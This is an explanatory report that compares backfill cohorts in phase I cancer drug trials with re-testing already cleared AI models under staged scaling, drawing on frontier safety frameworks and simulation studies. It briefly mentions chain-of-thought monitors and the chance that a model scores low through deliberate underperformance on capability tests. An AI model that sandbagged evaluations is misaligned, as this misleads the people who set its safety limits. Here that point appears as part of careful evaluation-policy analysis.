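# Re-testing already cleared AI models during staged scaling: what backfilling adds and what it costs

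## What does it mean to backfill a cleared capability tier?

Backfilling is a practice from early drug trials. Doctors raise the dose in steps, and while they test higher doses, they keep enrolling patients at lower doses that have already looked safe. The extra patients show more precisely how side effects grow with the dose, which helps locate the highest dose people can tolerate. AI developers also move in steps, from weaker models to stronger ones, and evaluate safety along the way. For them, backfilling would mean retesting models that have already passed their safety review. It is an open question whether this would improve the estimate of how far capability can safely rise enough to justify the testing. Nobody appears to have published a study that applies a backfill design to AI models, so much of the evidence comes from an analogy with drug trials that fits better in some places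 than in others.

### Doses, cohorts and backfill patients

A phase I trial is usually a drug's first test in people. In cancer research, its traditional aim is to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Investigators give a low dose to a small group of patients, called a cohort, and watch for dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), side effects serious enough to count against raising the dose. If the cohort tolerates the dose, the next cohort gets a higher one. The MTD is the highest dose with an acceptable probability of causing a DLT, which trial designers often set near 25 or 30 percent.

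The cohorts are tiny. *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* drew on 45 phase I trials published in 2017 and 2018, of which 44 had planned cohorts of three patients and one had planned cohorts of four. Three patients are too few to estimate a probability well. If a dose causes a DLT in 30 percent of people, the chance that none of three patients has one is 0.7³, or about 34 percent. With fifteen patients, that chance falls below half of one percent. This is the basic statistical reason for putting more people on a dose after it has passed.

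*BE-BOIN*, a trial design for drugs whose side effects may appear late, allows a lower dose to be backfilled if its observed rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is at or below a fixed boundary. A dose with a higher rate can still qualify if pooling its patients with those at the next dose up brings the combined rate under the boundary. Toxicity normally rises with dose, so a low rate at the next dose up suggests that the high rate at the lower dose was partly chance. In either case, the dose must also show some sign of working against the disease. Backfilling can run alongside escalation, and it is especially useful when escalation has to pause while doctors wait for late side effects, because new patients can still join the trial.

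In a cancer trial from 2026, backfilling turned up a DLT after escalation had found none. *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors* describes six escalation cohorts with 45 patients between them, none of whom had a DLT. The investigators then randomised further patients into three backfill cohorts. One cohort took 600 mg three times a day, a schedule that only one patient had tried during escalation. A patient in this cohort had the trial's only DLT, moderate nausea that lasted so long that the investigator judged it intolerable. One case in 15 patients, or 6.7 percent, was not enough to put the dose above the MTD, which the trial never identified. The true rate is still uncertain with so few patients, as the 95 percent confidence interval reaches up to about 32 percent.

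Backfilling in medicine has a second purpose, which is to help choose the best dose among the tolerable ones. *Determining doses for backfill cohorts based on patient-reported outcome* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats backfilling as a strategy for this kind of dose optimisation, and its design uses patients' reports of their quality of life to decide which doses should get more patients. Backfilling a trial therefore gives researchers some knowledge about benefit, and an AI developer gets nothing equivalent from re-testing an old model for safety.

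### Staged scaling and its triggers

Staged scaling means raising AI capability in steps, with a safety review after each step before the next one. Each step is a capability tier, represented by a model or training checkpoint of roughly that capability. A tier is cleared when its model passes the review. The highest acceptable tier is the most capable one whose estimated risk stays within the chosen limit.

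Actual practice is less tidy and rests on voluntary company policies, often called frontier safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies included capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for instance at helping a novice make a biological weapon, that call for stronger safeguards. Nine policies also covered when and how often to evaluate, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

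OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

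Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows the triggers most clearly. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still the newest listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. The first trigger is a regular schedule, under which Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and those internal models whose risks significantly exceed what earlier reports covered. The second is a jump in capability or risk. Anthropic must provide a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

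The calendar trigger comes closest to a standing re-test because it keeps including older models for as long as they stay deployed. But Anthropic commits to documenting each model's evaluations and their results, which it can apparently do with old results, and it expects to analyse similar models together. The 30-day rule also differs from a dose-escalation trial, where the next dose is given only after a decision, because Anthropic may publish its analysis when people inside the company are already using the model.

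In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a stricter form of staging in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). AI laboratories would agree on shared limits and track their progress with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model's log-perplexity over N tokens (words or pieces of words) is −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token that actually came next, so better prediction gives a lower number. Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that OpenAI had published its models' scores for the first time, and that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest.

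Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the current tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He did not set the first limit, but in a passage that Davidmanheim quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he wrote that he expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what they will be, and wrote that "we may not be testing for them today".

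Investigators find an MTD by watching what doses do to patients, whereas Pachocki would set this limit ahead of the evidence, because of what nobody yet knows how to look for. If laboratories did stop at such a limit, they could still study the models below it, much as a trial that has paused escalation goes on enrolling patients at the lower doses.

### How well the two sides match

| Phase I trial | Staged scaling | Quality of the match |
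|---|---|---|
| Dose | Capability tier | Fair: a dose has a unit, while tiers have no agreed scale |
| Patient | Evaluation run | **Weakest**: patients are separate cases, while runs of one model share its weights and the test's flaws |
| DLT | Failed safety test | Fair: a DLT is harm to a person, a failed test is a sign that harm could follow |
| MTD | Highest acceptable tier | **Weak**: the MTD has a numerical target, most AI thresholds do not, and safeguards can move the limit |
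| Backfill patient | Re-test of a cleared model | Depends on the kind of re-test |

The analogy is weakest in the patient row. Patients on the same dose have different bodies, and investigators need to average over those differences. Two runs of the same evaluation on the same model differ only in the randomness of the model's output, and perhaps in the wording of the questions. More runs reduce sampling error, which comes from having few observations, but not systematic error, which comes from the test itself.

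Suppose a model would give real help with a dangerous task on 10 percent of attempts, but a flawed test registers only half of those. With repeated runs, the measured rate will settle at 5 percent. The standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), is about 2.2 percentage points after 100 runs and about 0.2 after 10,000, so the estimate becomes ten times more precise but is still 5 points too low. A separately trained model of the same capability would be a closer counterpart to a new patient than another run is, but it is far more expensive to add.

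The MTD row is weak because a trial starts with a number for tolerable risk, and most AI developers don't have one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Some policies have changed since. Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research includes numbers: one way to meet it is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This measures ability, but doesn't specify what probability of harm would be too high. Extra data can narrow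 the estimate of a model's risk, but someone still has to set a limit to compare it with.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability can be deployed once its safeguards are good enough, so the highest acceptable tier rises when safeguards improve and drops when someone finds a way around them.

In the dose row, milligrams mean the same thing in every hospital. Perplexity was meant to be a common unit for AI models, but it has problems. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, raised a problem that seems more serious. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the first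 stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses everything that later training adds. On OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite almost three years of progress between them. A backfill design that used perplexity as its dose scale would put both models in one tier and count a re-test of GPT-4 as evidence about GPT-5.2, which few people who have used both would accept. A capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, would distinguish the two models, though its value depends on which benchmarks it includes.

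### Three kinds of re-test

A re-test is any further evaluation of a cleared model, and the word covers activities of very different value.

The simplest form of backfilling is running the same test again. Backfill cohorts in drug trials nominally do this, with the same drug, the same dose and the same definition of a DLT, but repetition achieves much less in AI because of the patient problem. It helps when the first evaluation was small: if a model failed none of 20 attempts, another 200 are informative. Rerunning an automated benchmark that already has thousands of questions adds almost nothing.

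A developer can also give the old model a new test that did not exist when the model passed or that covers a danger nobody had thought of. Clinical trials do something similar when they record quality of life in backfill patients as well as toxicity. A new test can expose a systematic error in the original clearance because it has different weaknesses from the old one. Scores on the new test cannot be compared with the old scores, however, so they can show a trend across tiers only if the developer runs the new test on several tiers.

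The remaining option is to keep the old test but strengthen the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. A model that failed a hacking task when it had to answer in one go may pass with better tools and a hundred attempts. Its weights haven't changed, so the earlier result was too low. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that safeguards may need updating when scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model, improves, even if the model's own capabilities stay constant. If stronger elicitation raises a cleared model's score a lot, evaluators have reason to suspect that they underestimated its successors too, provided they tested the successors in the same weak way.

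The last two kinds are therefore more useful for estimating the highest acceptable tier than the first kind, which most resembles a drug trial.

### The opposite practice

Developers also already use cleared models to justify testing new ones less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls this relative capability assessment. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the large AI developers. In this approach, a developer compares a new model with one it has evaluated before. The comparison can support clearing the new model if it is broadly weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or if it performs about as well as one that particular safeguards made safe and the developer will apply similar safeguards again. For biological risks, a developer might check whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model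 it has already released. The developer may start with a subset of the questions and run the full set only if the scores come close to a level of concern.

A model that passes this way can skip the more expensive assessments. Those include tests of whether a model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and simulations in which people attempt much of a threat scenario with and without the model's help. The Forum considers the relative method usually sufficient for models below the frontier. Anthropic's "significantly more capable" trigger is based on similar reasoning, and METR's (2025) template framework for developers has a separate heading for "similarly safe or safer models".

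The Forum also lists conditions for the comparison. Evaluators should prompt both models the same way, check that test questions have not leaked into the training data, and find out whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. The comparison can become unreliable when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length. Such a model may need separate tests even if it scores lower on the usual benchmarks.

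Developers can rely on earlier models for more than benchmark comparisons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for the safety of the newest models partly on the grounds that experience with prior Anthropic models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the newest ones. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

Clearing a new model by comparing it with an already cleared one relies on the old clearance, whereas backfilling adds evidence to it. The more a developer relies on old clearances, the stronger the case for at least a little backfilling. Suppose evaluators cleared five later models by comparing them with one reference model, which they had tested with weak elicitation. That mistake affects all five clearances, and re-testing the reference model is the easiest way to catch it.

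## What did backfilling achieve in drug trials?

In computer simulations, backfilling helps a trial find the MTD slightly more often. In the most favourable comparison, trials identified the MTD correctly 4 percentage points more often on average, with about 12 more patients per trial. Later comparisons found smaller gains or none. Some trials also finished sooner, though this depended heavily on their stopping rules. Many trial designers value backfilling mainly as a way to choose a good dose below the MTD.

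Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, because the true MTD in a real trial is unknown, so nobody can check whether the trial found it. In a simulation, statisticians choose the true probability of a DLT at each dose, and each set of these probabilities is called a scenario. A computer runs thousands of imaginary trials in each scenario, drawing every patient's outcome at random. The share of trials that pick the right dose is the correct selection rate, which statisticians can compare with and without backfilling.

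### How often trials found the right dose

*Backfilling Cohorts in Phase I Dose-Escalation Studies* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2023) reported the most encouraging results. The researchers took six doses from a real trial of a radioactive cancer drug, invented 17 scenarios for how toxicity might rise across them, and simulated 5,000 trials of each scenario. The target was a 30 percent chance of a DLT in the first six-week treatment cycle. Patients entered in cohorts of three, starting at the lowest dose. Whenever a dose looked safe enough to go higher, the backfilling version put two more cohorts of three on it, so a dose that passed at the first attempt had nine patients instead of three.

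These trials chose doses by fitting a curve to all the results so far. In the model, the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity at dose d is exp(β₀ + β₁d) / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁d)), where β₀ sets the general level of risk and β₁ sets how steeply it rises with dose. Every patient's outcome changes the estimates of β₀ and β₁, so extra patients on a low dose can shift the estimated risk at a high one. The next cohort received the dose with an estimated risk closest to 30 percent, within some safety limits, and the trials chose the final maximum tolerated dose the same way.

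With one cycle of follow-up, backfilling raised the correct selection rate in almost every scenario, by 4 points on average and 9 at most. The random error in each simulated rate was at most 1.4 points, so the average gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. Backfilling also raised the rate of "acceptable" selections by 5 points on average. Barnett and colleagues counted a selection as acceptable if the dose's true DLT rate was between 18 and 33 percent.

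The 9-point gain came in a scenario where DLT rates ran from 6 percent at the lowest dose to only 12 percent at the highest, so backfilling helped most when every dose was well within the limit. The one scenario without an improvement was a hard one, in which the MTD had a DLT rate of 30 percent and the dose below it had 25 percent. Correct selections fell slightly there, although acceptable ones rose.

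Barnett and colleagues also tried partial backfilling, which adds patients to a dose only after the drug has shown some activity at that dose or a lower one. This condition addresses the ethical concern about giving more patients a dose that probably does nothing for them. Partial backfilling usually performed better than one of the alternatives, full backfilling or none, and worse than the other. In one scenario it did worse than both, because more trials ended with a recommended dose that would have caused DLTs in 80 percent of patients.

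In August 2026, *BE-BOIN* reported a smaller gain from a different family of designs. Its simulations had five doses, a target DLT rate of 25 percent and three months of follow-up, with 10,000 trials in each of eight scenarios. TITE-BOIN, an older design, makes escalation decisions in much the same way but has no backfill patients, so comparing it with BE-BOIN isolates the effect of backfilling. TITE-BOIN found the MTD in 52.6 percent of trials and BE-BOIN found it in 55.4 percent, with 9.7 more patients per trial. Backfilling enlarged the stage that looks for the MTD by about a third, excluding the 40 patients in each trial who belonged to a later stage that compared two doses.

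According to *BE-BOIN*, a small gain of under 3 points from a third more patients is to be expected, because backfilling mostly adds patients at lower doses, and those patients may contribute only marginally to precision. The design's method of estimating the final DLT rates probably also limits the gain. It uses isotonic regression, which keeps each dose's observed rate unless a lower dose looks more toxic than a higher one, in which case it averages the two. This method fits no curve that would carry information from low doses to high ones. In a separate simulation, a logistic curve like the one Barnett and colleagues used could be more precise when it had the right shape, particularly if the MTD was the top dose, but it could do worse with the wrong shape.

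Two other studies found roughly no change in accuracy. Zhao, Yuan and Korn (2024) introduced BF-BOIN, the design that BE-BOIN builds on, in *Backfilling Patients in Phase I Dose-Escalation Trials Using Bayesian Optimal Interval Design*. They concluded that BF-BOIN maintained accuracy in finding the MTD and improved patient safety without lengthening trials. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of their quality-of-life design in each of ten scenarios. The design identified the MTD about as accurately as one that finished escalating before adding patients. They judged backfilling to be "of little use" to someone who strongly believes that the MTD is also the best dose.

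Chen and colleagues also compared four ways of assigning backfill patients: spreading them evenly at random, favouring doses with better quality of life, always choosing the best-performing dose, and always choosing the highest eligible dose. The four methods selected doses almost equally well. Increasing the sample size helped at first but often made little difference beyond a certain point. Chen and colleagues attributed this mainly to escalation decisions being made in sequence.

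The newest comparison is the least favourable for backfilling. Celum and Bagley (2026), in *A model-assisted design for phase I oncology drug combination trials incorporating backfill*, extended BF-BOIN to trials that search a grid of dose combinations for two drugs. They simulated 5,000 trials per scenario with a target DLT rate of 30 percent. Across the fifteen scenarios with at least one correct combination, the correct selection rate in the smallest version of the trial, with up to 30 escalation patients, averaged 43.8 percent with backfilling and 44.1 percent without it.

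Results varied widely across the scenarios behind that average. In one scenario, backfilling raised the rate from 52.9 to 61.3 percent. In another, where the MTD was the highest combination on the grid, the rate fell from 57.8 to 45.2 percent, even though the average trial had almost 15 more patients.

| Study | Change in correct selection rate | Extra patients | Change in trial length |
|---|---|---|---|
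| Barnett and colleagues, one cycle | +4 points | about 12 | about 6 weeks shorter |
| *BE-BOIN*, against TITE-BOIN | +2.8 points | 9.7 | about 1.6 months shorter |
| Celum and Bagley, smallest trials | −0.3 points | about 11 | about 2 weeks longer |

*Averages across simulated scenarios. The last two rows are calculated from the published results for each scenario, and the trial lengths in the BE-BOIN row include the later comparison of doses.*

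The choice of statistical method can matter as much as backfilling. BE-BOIN's simulations included a third design, BE-CRM, which also backfills but fits a curve to the data. It chose the correct dose 52.0 percent of the time on average, 3.4 points less than BE-BOIN. That gap is larger than the one between BE-BOIN and TITE-BOIN. But when the MTD was the highest dose, BE-CRM was correct 86.9 percent of the time, against 67.9 percent for BE-BOIN. BE-CRM tended to escalate aggressively, which helps when the highest dose is the MTD, but it also gave an average of 3.9 more patients a dose above the MTD.

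### A tendency towards caution

Backfilling affects the kind of mistake a trial makes more consistently than how often it makes one. In Celum and Bagley's smallest trials, the share that recommended a combination above the MTD fell from 23.7 percent without backfilling to 16.8 percent with it, averaged over the same 15 scenarios. The share of correct recommendations hardly changed, so trials with backfilling more often chose a combination that was too low.

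This explains the poor results when the highest combination was the right one, since caution can only hurt in that case. Celum and Bagley suspect false alarms. With only a few patients on each combination, a safe one can look toxic by chance, and more backfilling creates more opportunities for this to hold back escalation. An important part of any backfill design is therefore how the trial should respond when a lower dose looks worse than a higher one.

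BE-BOIN showed a milder version of the same pattern. Backfilling improved the correct selection rate by 2.4 to 4.4 points in seven of its eight scenarios. In the eighth, where the highest dose was the MTD, the rate fell by 0.4 points, which is small enough to be random error. The average number of patients treated above the MTD fell from 11.5 to 10.3, although the trials were larger.

The effect was stronger in the second half of Barnett and colleagues' work, which followed patients for three cycles instead of one to allow for side effects that appear late. The chance of a first DLT shrank by two thirds with each cycle, so a dose with a 30 percent DLT rate after one cycle had a rate of 37 percent after two and 39.1 percent after three. Waiting 18 weeks between cohorts would have made the trials very slow, so a new cohort entered every six weeks while earlier patients were still under observation.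 The model gave these earlier patients partial weight, so someone who had completed one of three cycles without a DLT counted as a third of an observation.

Under these conditions, backfilling noticeably lowered the correct selection rate in some scenarios. Barnett and colleagues highlight three where the rate was already low without backfilling, all with an MTD in the upper half of the dose range. They attribute the losses to more cautious escalation. Acceptable selections still rose in most scenarios, so many of the additional mistakes were probably small.

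For many modern drugs, the three-cycle result is likely to be more relevant than the 4-point gain, which applies to trials that assess only the first cycle. *BE-BOIN* cites a review of 36 trials of targeted cancer drugs in which 57 percent of the severe side effects occurred after the first cycle.

In the correct selection rate, a dose that is too high and a dose that is too low count as equally bad. Anyone more worried about setting the limit too high, as many people would be with AI, should value backfilling somewhat more than they would based on this rate alone. But a trial designer can also be more cautious without adding patients, for example by aiming for a DLT rate of 25 percent instead of 30.

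Even when dosing is cautious, backfilling can also harm more people. In Barnett and colleagues' one-cycle simulations, full backfilling slightly reduced the percentage of patients who had a DLT but increased the number in every scenario, because it enrolled more patients. If all the doses were unsafe, one mistaken escalation could expose three cohorts instead of one.

### When backfilling saves time

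Adding 12 patients made Barnett and colleagues' trials six weeks shorter because of one of the stopping rules, which they list in an earlier version of the paper, Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2022), *Backfilling Cohorts in Phase I Dose-Escalation Studies*. The rule ends the trial once at least three escalation cohorts have gone through a cycle and the estimate of the MTD is precise enough, meaning that the spread of its plausible values is less than 30 percent of their median. Results from backfill patients count towards that precision, so the trial can stop after fewer escalation cohorts. Each escalation cohort adds six weeks, whereas backfill patients add no time because they enter the trial alongside the next escalation cohort.

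Barnett and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated trials. Both escalated through the same doses and reached the fourth, 4.5 MBq (a unit of radioactivity). The trial without backfilling then treated two more cohorts at that dose and chose it as the MTD after 18 patients. The trial with backfilling had 30 patients, but only three received 4.5 MBq. It had so much data from lower doses that it met the precision rule early, and it recommended 3.5 MBq.

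The second trial was quicker because it spent less time at the dose nearest the limit. It relied on the fitted curve to make up for this, and an estimate can be precise but wrong if the curve has the wrong shape. The time saving also depends on a rule that lets the trial stop early, so backfilling would not shorten a trial that always runs ten escalation cohorts.

On average, each extra patient shortened the one-cycle trials by half a week and the three-cycle trials by 0.3 weeks. Barnett and colleagues assumed that backfill patients were available immediately, which they admit is optimistic. If patients arrive slowly, the trial either waits for them or continues with less data. Chen and colleagues warn that slow recruitment may supply too few backfill patients to compare doses properly, in which case investigators have to add another group after escalation anyway.

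The time saved and the gains in accuracy both depended on the Bayesian model's prior, its assumptions about the curve before it has any data. The results so far used the same vague prior with and without backfilling. In the 2022 version, Barnett and colleagues also chose a separate prior for each design to give it the best chance of success. With these priors, full backfilling shortened trials by seven weeks on average and added 16 patients under one-cycle follow-up and 18 under three-cycle follow-up. The largest gain in accuracy was 21 points, in a three-cycle scenario, but accuracy still did not improve in some scenarios with a high MTD.

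They had tuned the backfilling prior only for full backfilling, and partial backfilling performed worse as a result. With one cycle of follow-up, trials with partial backfilling were slightly longer on average than trials with none. A team that adds backfilling halfway through a trial without retuning its model may therefore do less well than one that planned it from the start.

BE-BOIN's results show how easily the effects of something else can be attributed to backfilling. Its trials lasted 49.6 months on average, against 51.2 for TITE-BOIN. These figures include the later comparison of two doses, which took the same time in every design, so the 1.6 months saved came from the search for the MTD. BF-BOIN trials also used backfilling but lasted 64.5 months. Under BF-BOIN, escalation pauses until every patient in the current escalation cohort has completed follow-up, while BE-BOIN and TITE-BOIN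 can make decisions with partial results. When the simulations used one month of follow-up instead of three and patients arrived faster, BF-BOIN and BE-BOIN both took about 18 months to find the MTD, with almost equal accuracy.

Backfilling more clearly saves time if investigators would have recruited the additional patients anyway. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *The Backfill i3+3 Design for Dose-Finding Trials in Oncology*, compared two ways of treating about 43 patients. Their own design, Bi3+3, assigned 30 patients to escalation and backfilled about 13 others at the same time. The alternative, the older mTPI-2 design, put 30 patients through escalation, chose a provisional MTD, and then treated 13 more at that dose. Across five scenarios, the Bi3+3 trials took about 490 days and the mTPI-2 trials about 617.

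This did not reduce accuracy. Bi3+3 found the true MTD in 38 percent of trials on average, compared with 35 percent for the alternative, even though the alternative put all its extra patients on the dose it estimated to be the MTD. The two designs have different escalation rules, so the comparison can't show that patients at lower doses are more informative than patients near the limit. Chen and colleagues found a similar time saving when they compared backfilling with an extra phase after escalation. Neither result means that backfilling would shorten a trial with no plan to add those patients.

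### Extra data that the decision rule ignores

Some trials collect backfill data but don't use them to decide how far to raise the dose. Barnett and colleagues give the example of the first human trial of STM 434, a drug for advanced solid tumours. The investigators raised the dose using the traditional 3+3 rule, in which three patients receive a dose and the trial moves to the next dose up if none has a DLT. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and a second DLT means the dose is too high.

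The protocol allowed backfilling at doses that had already passed, and several doses had four patients instead of three. Of the 32 patients who took part, three had a DLT. Two of those DLTs occurred among the three patients on the highest dose, 8 mg/kg every two weeks, so the investigators declared 4 mg/kg the MTD. None of the four patients who received that dose had a DLT.

Four patients can't establish much. Also, under the 3+3 rule, the additional backfill data don't affect the recommended next dose, so even 40 more patients at lower doses would not have changed the recommendations. They could have changed the doctors' overall view of the drug, and the trial's safety committee did consider more than the rule when it advised against treating a further group at the MTD.

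Other designers have deliberately kept backfill data out of escalation decisions. In *Controlled backfill in oncology dose-finding trials*, Dehbi, O'Quigley and Iasonos (2021) proposed assigning backfill patients at random to doses below the current one, mainly to learn how well those doses work. Liu and colleagues point out that these patients' results do not affect the next escalation cohort's dose. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the design and compared it with Bi3+3, which does take backfill patients into account during escalation.

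The design that ignored the backfill patients found the MTD more often than Bi3+3 in four of five scenarios. It was correct 46 percent of the time on average, against 38 percent for Bi3+3, and used 24 escalation patients instead of 30. This is probably because its model fits a single curve to all doses, while Bi3+3 mostly uses data from one dose at a time. The method of analysis made more difference here than having the backfill data available for escalation, and the results do not show that backfill data do harm.

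The same thing could easily happen with AI models. Suppose a company re-tests all its older models every quarter, but its policy permits the next step whenever the newest model passes its own evaluation. The re-tests may be useful for other purposes, such as finding a danger in a model customers already use, but they cannot improve the decision about the next step unless the policy specifies how an old model's results affect it.

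### Why trial designers backfill anyway

Interest in backfilling has grown despite these modest results because many researchers no longer see finding the MTD as the main goal. *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains why. Trials traditionally looked for the MTD because higher doses of older chemotherapy drugs usually worked better, and patients with a fatal disease and few alternatives accepted severe side effects. Later trials then used the MTD or a dose close to it.

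Most new cancer drugs act on a specific molecular pathway, and a dose below the MTD may work about as well with fewer side effects. Trials of some of these drugs find no MTD in the range tested. Patients may also take the drugs for months or years, so mild but constant diarrhoea that would hardly matter in a short trial can make someone stop taking a drug that was helping. The FDA therefore wants companies to compare several doses before approval, preferably by randomly assigning patients to them.

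The guidance gives backfilling a small role. It says that adding patients to existing dose groups "may be useful" for doses a company is considering for further development, because it provides more data on safety and activity before the proper comparison begins. The guidance is not binding, and it does not recommend backfilling for locating the MTD more accurately.

Dehbi and colleagues designed their method to test whether a drug's benefit levels off, so that raising the dose further adds side effects but little benefit. After the trial, they fit one curve in which the benefit keeps rising and another in which it reaches a plateau, and see which matches the data better. In their simulations, this could detect a plateau when there was one, which would justify recommending a dose below the maximum tolerated dose. The comparison requires patients on lower doses, because data from the highest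 dose alone can't show that a lower one works equally well.

Even for this purpose, simulated gains have been small. In the six BE-BOIN scenarios where the best dose was the MTD or the one just below it, the trials identified it 63.9 percent of the time with backfilling and 61.8 percent without. When the best dose was two levels below the MTD, no design found it in more than about 22 percent of trials, because the second stage compared only the estimated MTD and the next dose down. Backfill patients had received lower doses, but the design could not include those doses in the final comparison.

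*BE-BOIN* argues that the real benefit would be much larger, since doctors would also learn how the body processes the drug, how well patients tolerate it over time, and how it affects biological markers of the disease. That is plausible, but the simulation included none of this information, so its results don't show how much the information would help.

Spencer (2026), a patient advocate, writes in *Backfilling in early-phase oncology trials* that backfilling gives more people the chance to join a trial and may help doctors find an effective, tolerable dose sooner. For someone with advanced cancer, a place in a trial can be valuable in itself. BE-BOIN's designers likewise describe the primary objective of backfilling as enrolling as many patients as possible in the same amount of time.

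Few of these benefits apply to re-testing an AI model. *BE-BOIN* recommends backfilling when investigators want to find the best dose and patients arrive quickly relative to the length of follow-up. When the main goal is to find the MTD with as few patients as possible, it suggests that TITE-BOIN, which does not backfill, may be more appropriate. A developer who re-tests old models only to learn how far capability can safely rise is closer to the second situation.

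## How much can a weaker model's results say about where the limit lies?

Results from weaker models are most useful for predicting the risk of a stronger model that nobody has built yet. Once a developer can test a model close to the limit, each run on it gives far more information about the limit than a run on a weaker model. A standard formula shows this, provided that risk rises smoothly from tier to tier. Attempts to predict large models' results from those of small ones have often succeeded, but they also show how much such predictions depend on that condition.

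### What one run is worth

Suppose the chance p that a model fails a safety test rises with its capability tier x along a logistic curve, the shape that Barnett and colleagues fitted to drug doses:

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(r / (1 − r)) + b(x − L)

The left side is the log-odds of a failure, measured in logits. On the right, r is the highest risk the developer will accept, L is the tier at which the risk reaches r, and b is the slope. With a slope of 1 logit per tier, moving up one tier multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.7. The developer chooses r but has to estimate L and b from test results.

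One run on a model with failure chance p gives p(1 − p) units of information about the height of the curve at that tier. That is 0.21 units when p is 30 percent, but only about 0.02 when p is 2 percent. A model that fails one time in fifty will almost certainly pass its next run, so evaluators learn very little from another pass.

Distance from the limit matters too. Let u = x − L, which is negative for every model below the limit. Three sums over all the runs then determine how precisely the developer can locate L:

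- S₀ = Σ p(1 − p) is the total information.
- S₁ = Σ p(1 − p)u measures how far the information lies to one side of the limit.
- S₂ = Σ p(1 − p)u² measures how widely it is spread around the limit, and so how well the runs pin down the slope.

The variance of the estimated limit is 1 / (b²(S₀ − S₁²/S₂)), and the standard error is the square root of that.

The formula comes from how the curve moves when each unknown changes. Raising L by one tier lowers the log-odds by b at every tier, so the runs give b²S₀ units of information about L. Raising the slope by one unit changes the log-odds by u, so the runs give S₂ units of information about b. These two amounts of information overlap by −bS₁, because some results fit either change equally well. Accounting for the overlap leaves b²S₀ − b²S₁²/S₂ units of information about L, and the variance is one divided by this.

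The term S₁²/S₂ is therefore the loss from not knowing the slope. When weak models rarely fail, the limit may be far away, or it may be close, with the failure rate about to rise steeply. Runs on both sides of the limit would separate these explanations, and if they balanced exactly, S₁ would be zero and the loss would disappear. But staged scaling is meant to keep developers from going above the limit, so nearly all their data come from below it.

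### An illustration with four tiers

In this invented example, risk rises with a slope of 1 logit per tier, the acceptable risk is 30 percent, and the true limit is exactly at tier 4. The risk is therefore 2.1 percent at tier 1, 5.5 percent at tier 2, 13.6 percent at tier 3 and 30 percent at tier 4. The developer has made 100 independent runs at each tier.

Before tier 4 exists, the developer has results from three tiers, and the standard error of the estimated limit is 0.551 tiers. It would be 0.229 if the developer knew the slope. Testing tier 4 as well reduces the standard error to 0.203. The table shows how much another 100 runs would reduce it in each case.

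| Where the extra 100 runs go | Reduction before tier 4 exists | Reduction after testing tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 9% | 1.3% |
| Tier 2 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Tier 3 | 20% | 3.7% |
| Tier 4 | not possible | 27% |

*Reductions in the standard error of the estimated limit, from the formula above. The formula is an approximation for large samples, and it is rough at tier 1, where a developer would expect only two failures in 100 runs.*

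The extra runs at tier 3 add about 1.9 units of information in both columns. Before tier 4 exists, they add this to a total of only 3.3 units. The first 100 runs at tier 4 add another 21 units, so the contribution from tier 3 then hardly matters. If the other two tiers kept 100 runs each, even unlimited runs at tier 3 would leave a standard error of 0.274, which is higher than 100 runs at tier 4 would give.

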